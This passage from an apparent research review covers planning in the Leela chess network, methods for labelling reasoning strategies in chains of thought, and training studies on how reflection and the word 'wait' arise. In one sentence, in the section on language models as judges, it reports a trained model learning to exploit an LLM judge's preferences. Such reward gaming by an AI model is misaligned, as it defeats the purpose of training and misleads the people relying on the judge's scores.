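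The researchers also compared the pathways for the network's two highest-rated moves across many positions. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by an average of 7.05 per cent of all the features involved, or about 13 shared features. They conclude that Leela reasons about different moves in parallel. Its design may account for some of the separation, because the final layer calculates each move's score from that move's own start and end squares.

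### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows that a checkmate Leela's network can find but does not prefer is part of a pattern, at least in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The paper uses a method called the logit lens to see which move each layer would have chosen. The method skips the later layers and converts an earlier layer's activations straight into move probabilities.

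Later layers generally play better. When the researchers had the layers play each other, the first earned a rating of 609, the second-last 1,670 and the full network 2,268. But in some puzzles, an earlier layer chose the correct move and the full network did not. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They used nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, and required that Leela find the rest of the solution when given the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under the earlier rules. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks.

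In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles Leela got wrong, the correct line involves a sacrifice. The correct first move is usually a check or a capture, but Leela chose a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of these puzzles. In 97.0 per cent, its own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads. Only that layer's feed-forward part, the final step before the move scores, displaced it. This is evidence against the objection that earlier layers ranked the correct move first only by luck, which will sometimes happen in a network with so many layers.

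### Look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles

The researchers repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed there and the network had reached the right move by some other means. Patching again showed that the third-move square was unusually important. Zeroing the key entry in L12H12 again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

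A more direct test used puzzles that Leela got wrong, but in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the second-last layer ranked the correct move first. Zeroing the same entry removed that move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, so look-ahead was helping to rank the correct move first in at least some of them.

### The shift towards safe play

Since Leela usually replaced a forcing move with a quiet one, the researchers suspected that later layers favour safety. To check, they used the measure mentioned earlier, of how each layer's preferred moves would change a Stockfish concept such as king safety. For each layer they calculated

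Δc = Σ π(m) × (value of the concept after move m − value before it),

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This shift could be a side effect of better play, so the researchers tried to reverse it by steering. They found the direction in the activations that would most increase a concept's Δc in the network's final output, averaged over positions from ordinary games. They then added or subtracted a multiple of that direction.

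The best result came from changing the second-last layer to make Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The researchers then applied the same setting to the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it, and Leela solved 71.7 per cent of them. Changes in random directions worked much less well.

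These results support the idea that a preference for safety displaces the correct move, but they do not rule out other explanations. Most of the solutions are sacrifices, checks and captures, so any change that makes Leela more aggressive could raise its score. With the same steering, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to restore. A better test would use puzzles in which an early layer finds a quiet winning move and the final layer replaces it with an attack. If a preference for safety explains the results, steering towards aggression should not help there. The researchers acknowledge that they have not found the exact mechanism behind the preference.

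Leela's errors on the forgotten puzzles probably do not reflect its training target. Leela is trained to match the moves its search chooses, so the researchers ran the training search on each puzzle. On average, the search spent 93.1 per cent of its effort on the correct move. The researchers suggest that such positions rarely or never came up in training, and that Leela carried over a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games. The final layer helps on puzzles that Leela already solves, so simply removing it would not be a good fix.

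### Why finding look-ahead does not predict the move

Leela gives every legal move a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Look-ahead can raise the score of a sacrifice while a later layer raises the score of a quiet move by more. Patching and ablation can detect the effect of look-ahead on the sacrifice's score even when the later layer's effect leads Leela to choose the quiet move.

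In one forgotten checkmate in two turns, look-ahead clearly influenced the probability of the winning move, but Leela would have played a different move either way. Leela gave the winning move a probability of 5.8 per cent, and zeroing the key entry in L12H12 reduced this to 1.0 per cent. That fall of 1.79 in log odds is nearly as large as the average effect that Jenner and colleagues reported for patching the third-move square. Cruz similarly found that L12H12 carries information back from the third move of the best line even in puzzles where Leela does not choose that line.

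Jenner and colleagues could not have seen this problem, because they kept only puzzles that Leela solved. This made sense for testing whether look-ahead exists, since they needed to know which future moves to look for. But it also removed every position in which the final move might not match the look-ahead.

Such a gap is less likely in the Sokoban experiments, because an intervention counted as a success only if the agent finished the puzzle by the new route. But even at the layer where interventions worked best, attempts to redirect a box failed about one time in five. To predict what a network will do, researchers need to know what else affects its choice and how strongly, as well as whether it plans.

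A wrong move also doesn't show that a network failed to look ahead. Leela's final choices in the 8,648 puzzles were wrong, but in nearly two thirds of the puzzles it preferred the winning move until the last step of its calculation. Someone who saw only the final choices would reasonably conclude that it had overlooked the winning moves.

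## Sorting written reasoning into named strategies

A reasoning model writes out something that reads like a plan, so anyone with access to the text can look for strategies in it without the probes and patching needed to find a plan inside a chess network. Psychologists have studied similar material for decades by asking people to think aloud while solving problems. Researchers cut such text into steps, label the steps from a list of behaviours, count the labels and compare the counts across solvers. The counts describe the text, which may not match the computation behind the answer. They also depend on the list chosen and on who or what does the labelling.

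### A labelled solution

One widely used list has four behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues proposed it in 2025, in a study of language models learning a number game called Countdown. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, give definitions that come down to this:

- Verification means checking a step or a result against known rules or data.
- Backtracking means returning to an earlier point to correct a mistake or try another path.
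- Subgoal setting means breaking a problem into smaller intermediate goals.
- Backward chaining means starting from the desired result and working out what it would require.

Suppose ten people pay £55 for cinema tickets, which cost £7 for an adult and £4 for a child, and the question is how many of the ten are adults. A short chain of thought might look like this:

| Step | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
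| 1 | Try six adults: 6 × 7 + 4 × 4 = 58. That isn't 55. | Verification |
| 2 | Guessing could take a while, so go back to the start. | Backtracking |
| 3 | I could find the number of adults if I knew how much extra they paid. | Backward chaining |
| 4 | First, work out what ten children would pay. | Subgoal setting |
| 5 | 10 × 4 = 40, so the adults paid 15 extra. | None |
| 6 | Each adult pays 3 extra, and 15 ÷ 3 = 5. | None |
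| 7 | Wait, let me check: 5 × 7 + 5 × 4 = 55. | Verification |

Even in this example, two careful people could disagree about the labels. Step 1 might be trial and error rather than verification, and step 3 could count as setting a subgoal, since working backwards from a goal usually produces one. The label on step 1 matters if the researchers count steps, because it determines whether the solution has one verification or two. If they record only whether each behaviour is present, verification is present either way, because step 7 is clearly a check.

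The four labels also leave out the mathematics. Steps 5 and 6, where most of the problem is solved, have no label. Someone who used a different method, such as writing down two equations and solving them, could receive the same four labels.

### Longer lists from the study of people

In the 1980s the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld used larger units, dividing recordings of people solving problems into episodes of reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying. In the ticket problem, step 1 would be exploration, steps 2 to 4 planning, steps 5 and 6 implementation, and step 7 verification. Episodes make it easy to see how solvers divide their time. Schoenfeld's students often read a problem, picked a direction and stuck to it, whereas an expert moved back and forth between episodes.

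Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, drew up a much longer list from research in cognitive science. Its 28 elements fall into four groups:

- four properties of sound reasoning, such as logical coherence
- five controls over one's own reasoning, such as self-awareness (judging what one knows and can do)
- seven ways of organising information, such as by cause or by sequence
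- twelve operations, including verification, backtracking and backward chaining

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 annotate 192,212 chains of thought. It marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Most of the chains came from 16 text models that each answered 10,597 problems. Another 18,000 were on image problems and came from a dataset of curated examples, so they do not show how any one model reasons.

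### Comparing models with people

To compare people and models directly, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems. Ten were story problems like the one about tickets, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy (for example, for a friend's slow replies to texts), and ten were open-ended case analyses. They collected 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from 236 people, and one solution to each problem from each of 15 models.

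Longer texts have more room for every element, and the models wrote more, with a median of 475 words against 326. The researchers therefore adjusted each score:

adjusted score = score × log 368 / log w,

where w is the number of words and 368 is the median length of all the texts. In a text twice that long, a score of 2 becomes 1.79.

After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements still scored higher in the models than in people. Li and colleagues single out self-awareness and context awareness (taking account of one's circumstances, including other people) as two controls that scored higher in people. They conclude that models have nearly all the elements of human reasoning but differ from people in how they monitor and control those elements.

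That comparison mixes right and wrong answers in very different proportions. Only 38 per cent of the human transcripts were correct, while the published averages imply a figure of about 80 per cent for the models. Correct solutions tend to contain more of most elements in both groups, so some of the gap between people and models may be a gap between right and wrong answers. The averages for correct solutions alone give a different picture:

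| Element | People, all | Models, all | People, correct only | Models, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Organising steps in sequence | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
| Working forward from the facts | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Verification | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Context awareness | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

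Among correct solutions, most of the gap in logical coherence disappears and the gap in self-awareness reverses. People may also use more of these elements than the transcripts show because, as Li and colleagues point out, people thinking aloud tend to skip well-practised steps.

Changes within each group are more informative. From the story problems to the case analyses, the models' average score for verification fell by 0.76 and people's by only 0.16. For evaluation, judging whether the reasoning as a whole is on track, the scores fell by 0.72 and 0.08. Li and colleagues suggest that models check their work where an answer can be recalculated because their training rewarded them on problems of that kind. People's verification scores started low and had less room to fall, but that can't explain the whole difference, since their evaluation scores started higher and barely fell.

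Wrong answers also differ between people and models. Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct solutions and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, while the models' averages differed by only 0.17. Coherent reasoning from a model is therefore little evidence that its answer is right. A lack of checking was a better sign of error, with verification averaging 0.79 in the models' correct solutions and 0.21 in their incorrect ones.

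Li and colleagues then tested whether the elements could improve performance. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write advice for each type of problem, based on the order in which elements tend to appear in successful solutions. With this advice, the five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, while the five weakest lost 3.6 points across all types. The gain is hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the reference answers for problems without a checkable solution, and GPT-4.1 graded the models against those references. Some answers may have scored better because the advice made them more like Claude's, so advice from a different model would be a fairer test.

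### Lists drawn from the text

To avoid the limits of a fixed list, some researchers have a language model build the list from the chains of thought themselves.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, did this for three open models answering questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. (The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.) Their method has five steps:

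1. GPT-4o reads the responses and proposes contrasts between ways of reasoning, such as top-down against bottom-up. This produced 4,057 contrasts, many of them near-duplicates.
2. Another model converts each contrast into a list of numbers, so that contrasts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A clustering program groups the similar ones. It settled on six groups and kept the most central contrast in each.
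4. GPT-4o writes a description of both sides of each remaining contrast.
5. GPT-4o assigns every response to one side or the other.

The researchers compared the models using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. The three models barely differed on the four standard behaviours (about 0.1), but differed by up to 0.4 on the new contrasts.

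Their most striking result is that the format of the training questions affected the models' reasoning more than the subject did. They trained versions of a small reasoning model on the same mathematics problems, either with five answers to choose from or with none. Changing the format shifted the contrasts by up to 1.5, while changing the subject from mathematics to general knowledge shifted them by less than 0.2. Models trained on multiple-choice questions tended to consider several approaches early on, while those trained without options tended to follow one approach and check it repeatedly. An observer might easily mistake either habit for the model's own way of thinking, even though it came from the question format.

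Chen and colleagues' method, LOT, looks for whatever distinguishes the reasoning of two particular models. Llama 3.3 compares both models' reasoning on the same question and lists the differences. It then labels further examples with these features, and a simple classifier learns to predict from the labels which model wrote each example. When the classifier makes a mistake, Llama looks for more differences and adds them to the list. The models have code names so that Llama can't use information about them from its training data.

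The study covers 24,444 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and code. For pairs of models that differ greatly in size, origin or speciality, the classifier was right 80 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did worse on similar models. On one set of mathematics problems, it was right only 65 per cent of the time when distinguishing a DeepSeek model from AceReason-Nemotron, a further-trained version of that model. Some tests were also very small. Those on the hardest mathematics problems had only 15 questions, so a score of 80 per cent means 12 correct classifications, which guessing would match or beat about one time in 57.

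The lists themselves seem fairly stable. When Chen and colleagues built one five times from different random starting points, most of the themes appeared in at least four of the five. The features are also easy to read:

- Small versions of the Qwen3 model often went round in circles or kept switching between scientific theories, while the largest version more reliably recalled relevant knowledge.
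- Seed-Coder, a model whose reasoning training used only programming tasks, wrote a Python function for 20 per cent of mathematics problems.
- Phi-4-reasoning-plus spent many steps checking that its answer was in the required format.

To test whether such habits affect accuracy, the researchers had four small Qwen3 models summarise their own reasoning and then add or remove steps according to which features were associated with correct answers. The models then expanded the edited summaries back into full reasoning. Accuracy on hard science questions rose by 3.3 to 5.7 per cent for three of the four. The edited versions also beat summaries that the models had expanded without editing, so the gains did not come from the rewriting alone.

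### Differences in style

Two models can use the same strategy and still be told apart, just as two people can solve a problem in the same way but have recognisable writing styles. To find the divisors of 284, Seed-Coder used much the same mathematical idea as Qwen3-8B but wrote it as code. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's checks on its answer format have little to do with solving the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that these checks come from training, which rewards a correct answer only if a program can find it in the text.

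Counting keywords is especially prone to this confusion. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, the model trained without answer options wrote "wait" 8.76 times per response, compared with 1.89 for the one trained on multiple choice. But "wait" doesn't always signal a change of mind. In the ticket problem, it introduces a successful check, and the step that does change course doesn't contain it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Phi-4-reasoning-plus writes "But wait" and then rereads the formatting instructions.

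*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests automatic measures of variety against human judgement. It counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools, how the solver sets up the problem, or the point of view (such as coordinates instead of pure geometry). Seventeen people with degrees in engineering-related fields applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions, with two people judging each pair.

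Two common measures, one based on shared words and the other on similarity of meaning, often did not match these judgements. One reason is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text, such as restated conditions and routine set-up, whatever their approach. For the typical problem in the study, the overlap in words was about 61 per cent. The measures were also so sensitive to rewording that small changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, could make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches.

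Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's solutions more alike, so some researchers add a reward for variety. In the 2026 study, 16 correct solutions from a small Qwen model contained 2.30 different approaches on average before training and 1.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning. With an added reward for varied wording, the figure was even lower, at 1.52, a loss that measuring variety by wording alone would have missed.

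### Language models as judges

All four studies use a language model to apply the labels, because people could not read so much text. The studies vary widely in how well the labels were checked.

| Study | Model that labels | Check against people |
|---|---|---|
| *Cognitive Foundations* | GPT-4.1 | Two people scored a pilot set, which the team used to refine the instructions; no agreement rate for the final labels |
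| *The CoT Encyclopedia* | GPT-4o | Four people reviewed 25 responses each and found 92–97% of the results reasonable |
| *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* | Llama 3.3 | None reported |
| *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* | GPT-5.2 | Matched the human labels on 85% of 80 pairs; people agreed with each other on 80% |

The figure of 92 to 97 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers saw GPT-4o's analysis and judged whether it was reasonable, so they could accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. Only one person reviewed each response, so we don't know how often two reviewers would have agreed. However, the reviewers accepted only 51 per cent of analyses based on the four standard behaviours, so they were not simply agreeing with everything.

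LOT tests its labels indirectly, by using them to predict which model wrote a text. But wrong labels can also be predictive. For example, if Llama wrote "circular reasoning" whenever a text was long and repetitive, the label would help to identify small models whether or not their reasoning was circular.

The 2026 study on phrasing has the best check of the four, and its figures show where the difficulty lies. Some agreement happens by chance, which a measure called Cohen's kappa allows for:

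κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two people agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80 per cent. If they called about half the pairs different, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.6, which is respectable but far from perfect. GPT-5.2 differed from them on only two of the 64 pairs. It differed from the final labels on 12 pairs overall, so the other 10 must be among the 16 that the two people disputed and the researchers then settled themselves. The model is reliable on clear cases, but the disputed ones may have no right answer. The researchers repeated the analysis with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge and reached the same conclusions.

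A language model that works as a judge for measuring how varied solutions are can still fail when its judgments are used as a training reward. When the same researchers rewarded a model for solutions that a language model judged to be different, the model being trained learned to exploit the judge's preferences and did not find more approaches.

The lists themselves also create difficulties. With 28 elements, the same sentence can count towards several, and some elements are hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues separate verification, which concerns a particular step or conclusion, from evaluation, which concerns the reasoning as a whole. Step 1 of the ticket solution could be either, because it checks one guess and the result leads the solver to give up guessing. *The CoT Encyclopedia* has the opposite problem, because it puts each response on one side of every contrast. A long response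 that works top-down for one page and bottom-up for the next still gets only one of those two labels.

### Reasoning beside play and brain activity

Labels are easier to interpret alongside a record of what the solver did. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record from 32 people who learned unfamiliar video games while a scanner measured their brain activity. The games are small grids of coloured squares, and players must discover the rules by trial and error. The researchers gave eight open reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families a text description of the same games, with objects named only by colour.

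The models wrote a chain of thought before every move. The researchers describe eight modes of reasoning in these texts and illustrate them with excerpts. In the one DeepSeek V3.2 run they plot, the reasoning was long at the start of each attempt and whenever something new happened, and shrank to brief notes during routine play. People might well do the same, but the human players did not think aloud, so there is no human text to compare.

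The comparison with people is therefore based on their play. Botos and colleagues counted the moves each player needed to win a level for the first time, and measured how far each model's distribution of counts was from the human one. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest, with a distance of 0.28. Two systems trained only by reinforcement learning had distances above 3 because they needed far more practice.

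This match in timing covers only the levels that a player won. People won 75 per cent of levels and the best model won 65 per cent. V4-Pro was not among the top three, so it won no more than 55 per cent. A model that wins mainly the easier levels could match human timing on those without learning as people do.

After their first win, the models played less like people. People needed a median of 32 moves to win a level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. The researchers attribute most of this gap to models repeating their first winning route exactly, even when they had already described a shorter one in their reasoning. The larger Qwen models did this less, and DeepSeek's models almost never did. A study that labelled only the written reasoning could have credited the models with a strategy they described but did not use.

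The brain data support a narrower claim. Botos and colleagues showed the models the same game states that the people had seen and used the models' activations to predict the people's brain activity. In visual areas, the best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.07 to 0.10 with the measured activity, while the best reinforcement-learning system stayed below 0.015. A model with random weights did about as badly as the reinforcement-learning systems, so the better predictions depend on what the models learned in training.

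But Botos and colleagues recorded the activations before the models had written anything, with reasoning switched off. Adding hints to the prompt about how such games work made little difference to the match. The researchers therefore conclude only that the models represent the state of the game somewhat as people do, not that the models plan or reason in the same way.

### When the chain of thought is hidden

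Every reasoning model in these comparisons has publicly available weights, so researchers could run it and read all of its reasoning. Companies that offer a model only through their own service can withhold that text. OpenAI did so in 2024 with its first reasoning model, o1, and showed users a summary written by a model instead. The findings above therefore apply to open models, and closed ones may reason differently.

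Summaries are a poor substitute for the full reasoning text in this kind of research. A summary of the ticket solution might read "compare the bill with the price of ten children's tickets, then divide the difference by 3", which keeps the method but omits the failed guess, the change of approach and the final check. Three of the four standard behaviours would score at or near zero. The summary would also have the style of the model that wrote it, so a method like LOT might distinguish the summarisers rather than the reasoning models. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, condensing and re-expanding the reasoning of one small Qwen3 model, with no other change, significantly lowered its accuracy.

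## Training experiments on where a reasoning strategy comes from

When a model's chain of thought is full of checks and fresh starts, reinforcement learning may have produced the habit, or the model may have picked it up earlier from text. The chain of thought doesn't show which, so researchers examine the model before and after each stage of training, or change the text it is trained on before reinforcement learning and see whether that changes what reinforcement learning does. Most of these experiments use zero-RL, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example.

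### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

The phrase "aha moment" comes from a response that R1-Zero wrote partway through its training. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, with a > 1. The model squared both sides twice, reached an equation in x⁴, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and started again. In the excerpt that DeepSeek published, the second attempt opens with the same step as the first, so the excerpt doesn't show the model switching to a better method.

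DeepSeek also tracked reflection across the whole run by counting ten words that three people had chosen as signs of it, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the number of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In the *Nature* version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this a distinct change in the model's reasoning and write that a model with the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies".

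The surge in "wait" came at about the same time as a change in the maximum response length, which may partly explain it. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in both response length and accuracy to this change.

### Reflection in the base model

R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, wrote similar passages before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave it 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using DeepSeek's prompt. Answering a question about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another response, it wrote "Aha!" before trying a new mathematical identity.

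Liu and colleagues counted such cases by combining a keyword search with labels from GPT-4o-mini, because each method made mistakes that the other could catch. They searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", but left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. By this measure, reflection was fairly common in DeepSeek-V3-Base and more common in R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent in this model but did not introduce it.

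Part of the increase in reflective words that DeepSeek reported may reflect longer responses, because DeepSeek did not adjust its word counts for length. On the MATH questions, the average correct response grew eightfold, from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero. If responses to DeepSeek's own test questions grew by a similar amount, a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words would mean that they did not become more frequent per page. Length alone cannot explain the rise of "wait", which went from almost absent to common.

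The longer responses may themselves be partly a side effect of the training method. In the method that DeepSeek used, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the push that training gives to each token of a response is roughly

A / n,

where A is how far the response scored above or below its group's average and n is the number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have A = −1. Each token of a 500-token answer gets a push of −0.002, but each token of a 5,000-token answer gets only −0.0002. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division in training a small Qwen model, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up. This shows that the bias is real, though not how much it contributed to R1-Zero's long responses.

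They also tested whether reflection helps. For each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, they collected 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. In nearly half the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This is weak evidence that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly. A fairer test would stop an attempt partway and continue it from that point twice, once with reflection and once without.

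### Two models learn the same game

If base models already reflect, differences between them might explain why reinforcement learning helps some more than others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge, so differences in skill should come mostly from how a player searches for a solution.

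Researchers trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with low scores. At around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb, eventually reaching about 60 per cent. Llama reached only about 30 per cent.

GPT-4o-mini then labelled the models' texts for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama, and more often even than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's verification and backtracking increased as its scores improved, while Llama's stayed rare.

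This is only a correlation, since Qwen and Llama also differ in training text and many other ways. To test for a cause, Gandhi and colleagues had to change the behaviours within one model.

### Adding the missing behaviours

The researchers primed the models by briefly fine-tuning them on sample Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the solutions to show specific behaviours. One set contained all four behaviours, one contained only backtracking, and each of the other three combined backtracking with one other behaviour.

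Two control sets tested whether fine-tuning on long samples helps merely by teaching a model to write more before it answers. One had an empty chain of thought, and the other had meaningless placeholder tokens in its place, matched in length to the samples with all four behaviours. Another set had all four behaviours but only wrong solutions.

| What Llama saw before reinforcement learning | Countdown accuracy afterwards |
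|---|---|
| No samples | About 30% |
| Empty chains of thought | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens of matching length | About 30–35% |
| Correct solutions with all four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
| Wrong solutions with all four behaviours | The same as with correct solutions |

The result for wrong solutions is the most surprising. Correct answers could still matter, because the later reinforcement learning rewarded only those. Llama apparently picked up ways of searching from the samples, then learned from the rewards which searches worked.

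When Llama had first been trained on samples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Each of these last two persisted when the samples paired it only with backtracking. A behaviour can therefore fade because another works better on the task, even if it is useful by itself.

Late in training, Qwen also stopped putting many of its checks into words. It had earlier written remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", but now it just tried one candidate after another until it found the answer. A count of explicit verification would fall, although the model was still rejecting wrong candidates.

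### Changing the pretraining text

Priming used Countdown solutions, so it may have taught Llama about the game as well as the behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with general mathematical text from OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages. They first checked 200,000 documents from this and a similar collection and found that backtracking and verification were uncommon even there.

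They then built two sets of documents, one rich in the four behaviours and one with almost none. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same format, with a question, a train of thought and an answer, and each came to 8.3 million tokens. They continued Llama's pretraining (learning to predict text) on one set or the other, then trained it on Countdown with reinforcement learning as before. Llama did about as well as Qwen after pretraining on the rich set, but improved only a little after pretraining on the other.

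The text amounts to less than a millionth of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek's base model was trained on, although text at the end of pretraining may have more influence than the same amount spread throughout. A developer could easily include enough worked reasoning to change how a model learns later without intending to teach reflection.

### How far the causal evidence reaches

These experiments provide good causal evidence because they kept the model and the reinforcement learning the same and changed only the text the model was trained on beforehand. At least for Llama on Countdown, showing the model these behaviours first led to much greater improvement.

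These experiments do not isolate each behaviour. Every successful priming set included backtracking, so they do not show whether verification alone would have worked. The placeholder text contained no mathematics, so comparing against it cannot separate the effect of the four behaviours from the general benefit of training on worked arithmetic. The OpenWebMath control largely addresses this second problem because both sets contained mathematical reasoning, but documents with more backtracking may also differ in subject or difficulty.

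Gandhi and colleagues call the behaviours necessary for self-improvement. "Helpful" is a safer word, because ordinary Llama also improved, from a low score to about 30 per cent. The researchers expect the most useful behaviours to vary by task and suggest studying programming, games and creative writing.

Liu and colleagues found related evidence in ordinary mathematics. They trained versions of the same small Llama model by reinforcement learning and averaged each version's scores on five sets of problems. The original model improved from 3.3 to 6.8 per cent. A version that had first received extra pretraining on mathematical text, including questions joined to their answers, improved from 0.1 to 20.7 per cent. Pretraining text can therefore greatly affect how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, but the experiment did not vary the four behaviours separately from mathematical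 knowledge.

### The history of "wait"

Developers of some open models have released versions from several stages of training, so researchers can look for when a habit first appears. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, did this for the word "wait". They counted it in mathematical solutions from 120 models and grouped most of the models by training history. They classed a model as using the word if it wrote it at least once per 20,000 tokens on average.

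| Training history | Models that use "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base model that lacks it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on worked reasoning, from a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 runs in the first row raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of them the model still almost never wrote "wait". For example, Open-Reasoner-Zero improved from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Phrases such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it.

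The gains are hard to interpret because a base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Kou and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.9 to 76.0 per cent after training. But Liu and colleagues got 69.0 per cent from the same base model on the same test by giving it the bare question and always taking the most likely next token. Much of the gain may have been ability the model already had but did not use with Kou and colleagues' prompt. The runs still show that a model can score highly without writing "wait", but the median overstates how much new skill it acquired.

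The 18 runs also come from only nine base models, all from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Kou and colleagues excluded released models whose published accuracy they could not roughly reproduce. They added this rule after seeing some low scores, but it makes little difference to the result. If the excluded models are included, 22 of 23 runs leave the word almost absent.

OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, began using "wait" often before reinforcement learning. It used the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during its main pretraining, but 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage on more carefully selected text that included worked reasoning. The model also gained much of its mathematical ability during mid-training, as its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.1 to 35.7 per cent.

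### What reinforcement learning does to the word

Before zero-RL, OLMo-3 already used the word "wait" 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens. During zero-RL, the rate rose to 17.0, then fell to 12.4 by the end. In MiMo-7B, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

This growth depends on the details of the training. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model with their own method, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value after 400 steps. In the developers' run, it had risen to 1.58 times the starting value by the same step.

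The use of "wait" also changed. On one problem that OLMo-3 solved both before and after zero-RL, it wrote "wait" 10 times before and 36 times after, in solutions of roughly similar length. The base model used it for questions such as "Wait, is that correct?" The trained model also used it without correcting anything, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1".

In a more direct experiment, Kou and colleagues tried to train a small Qwen model to use the word "Wait", which it had lacked. They fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait", and the model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in about 3 million tokens, while the model's accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent.

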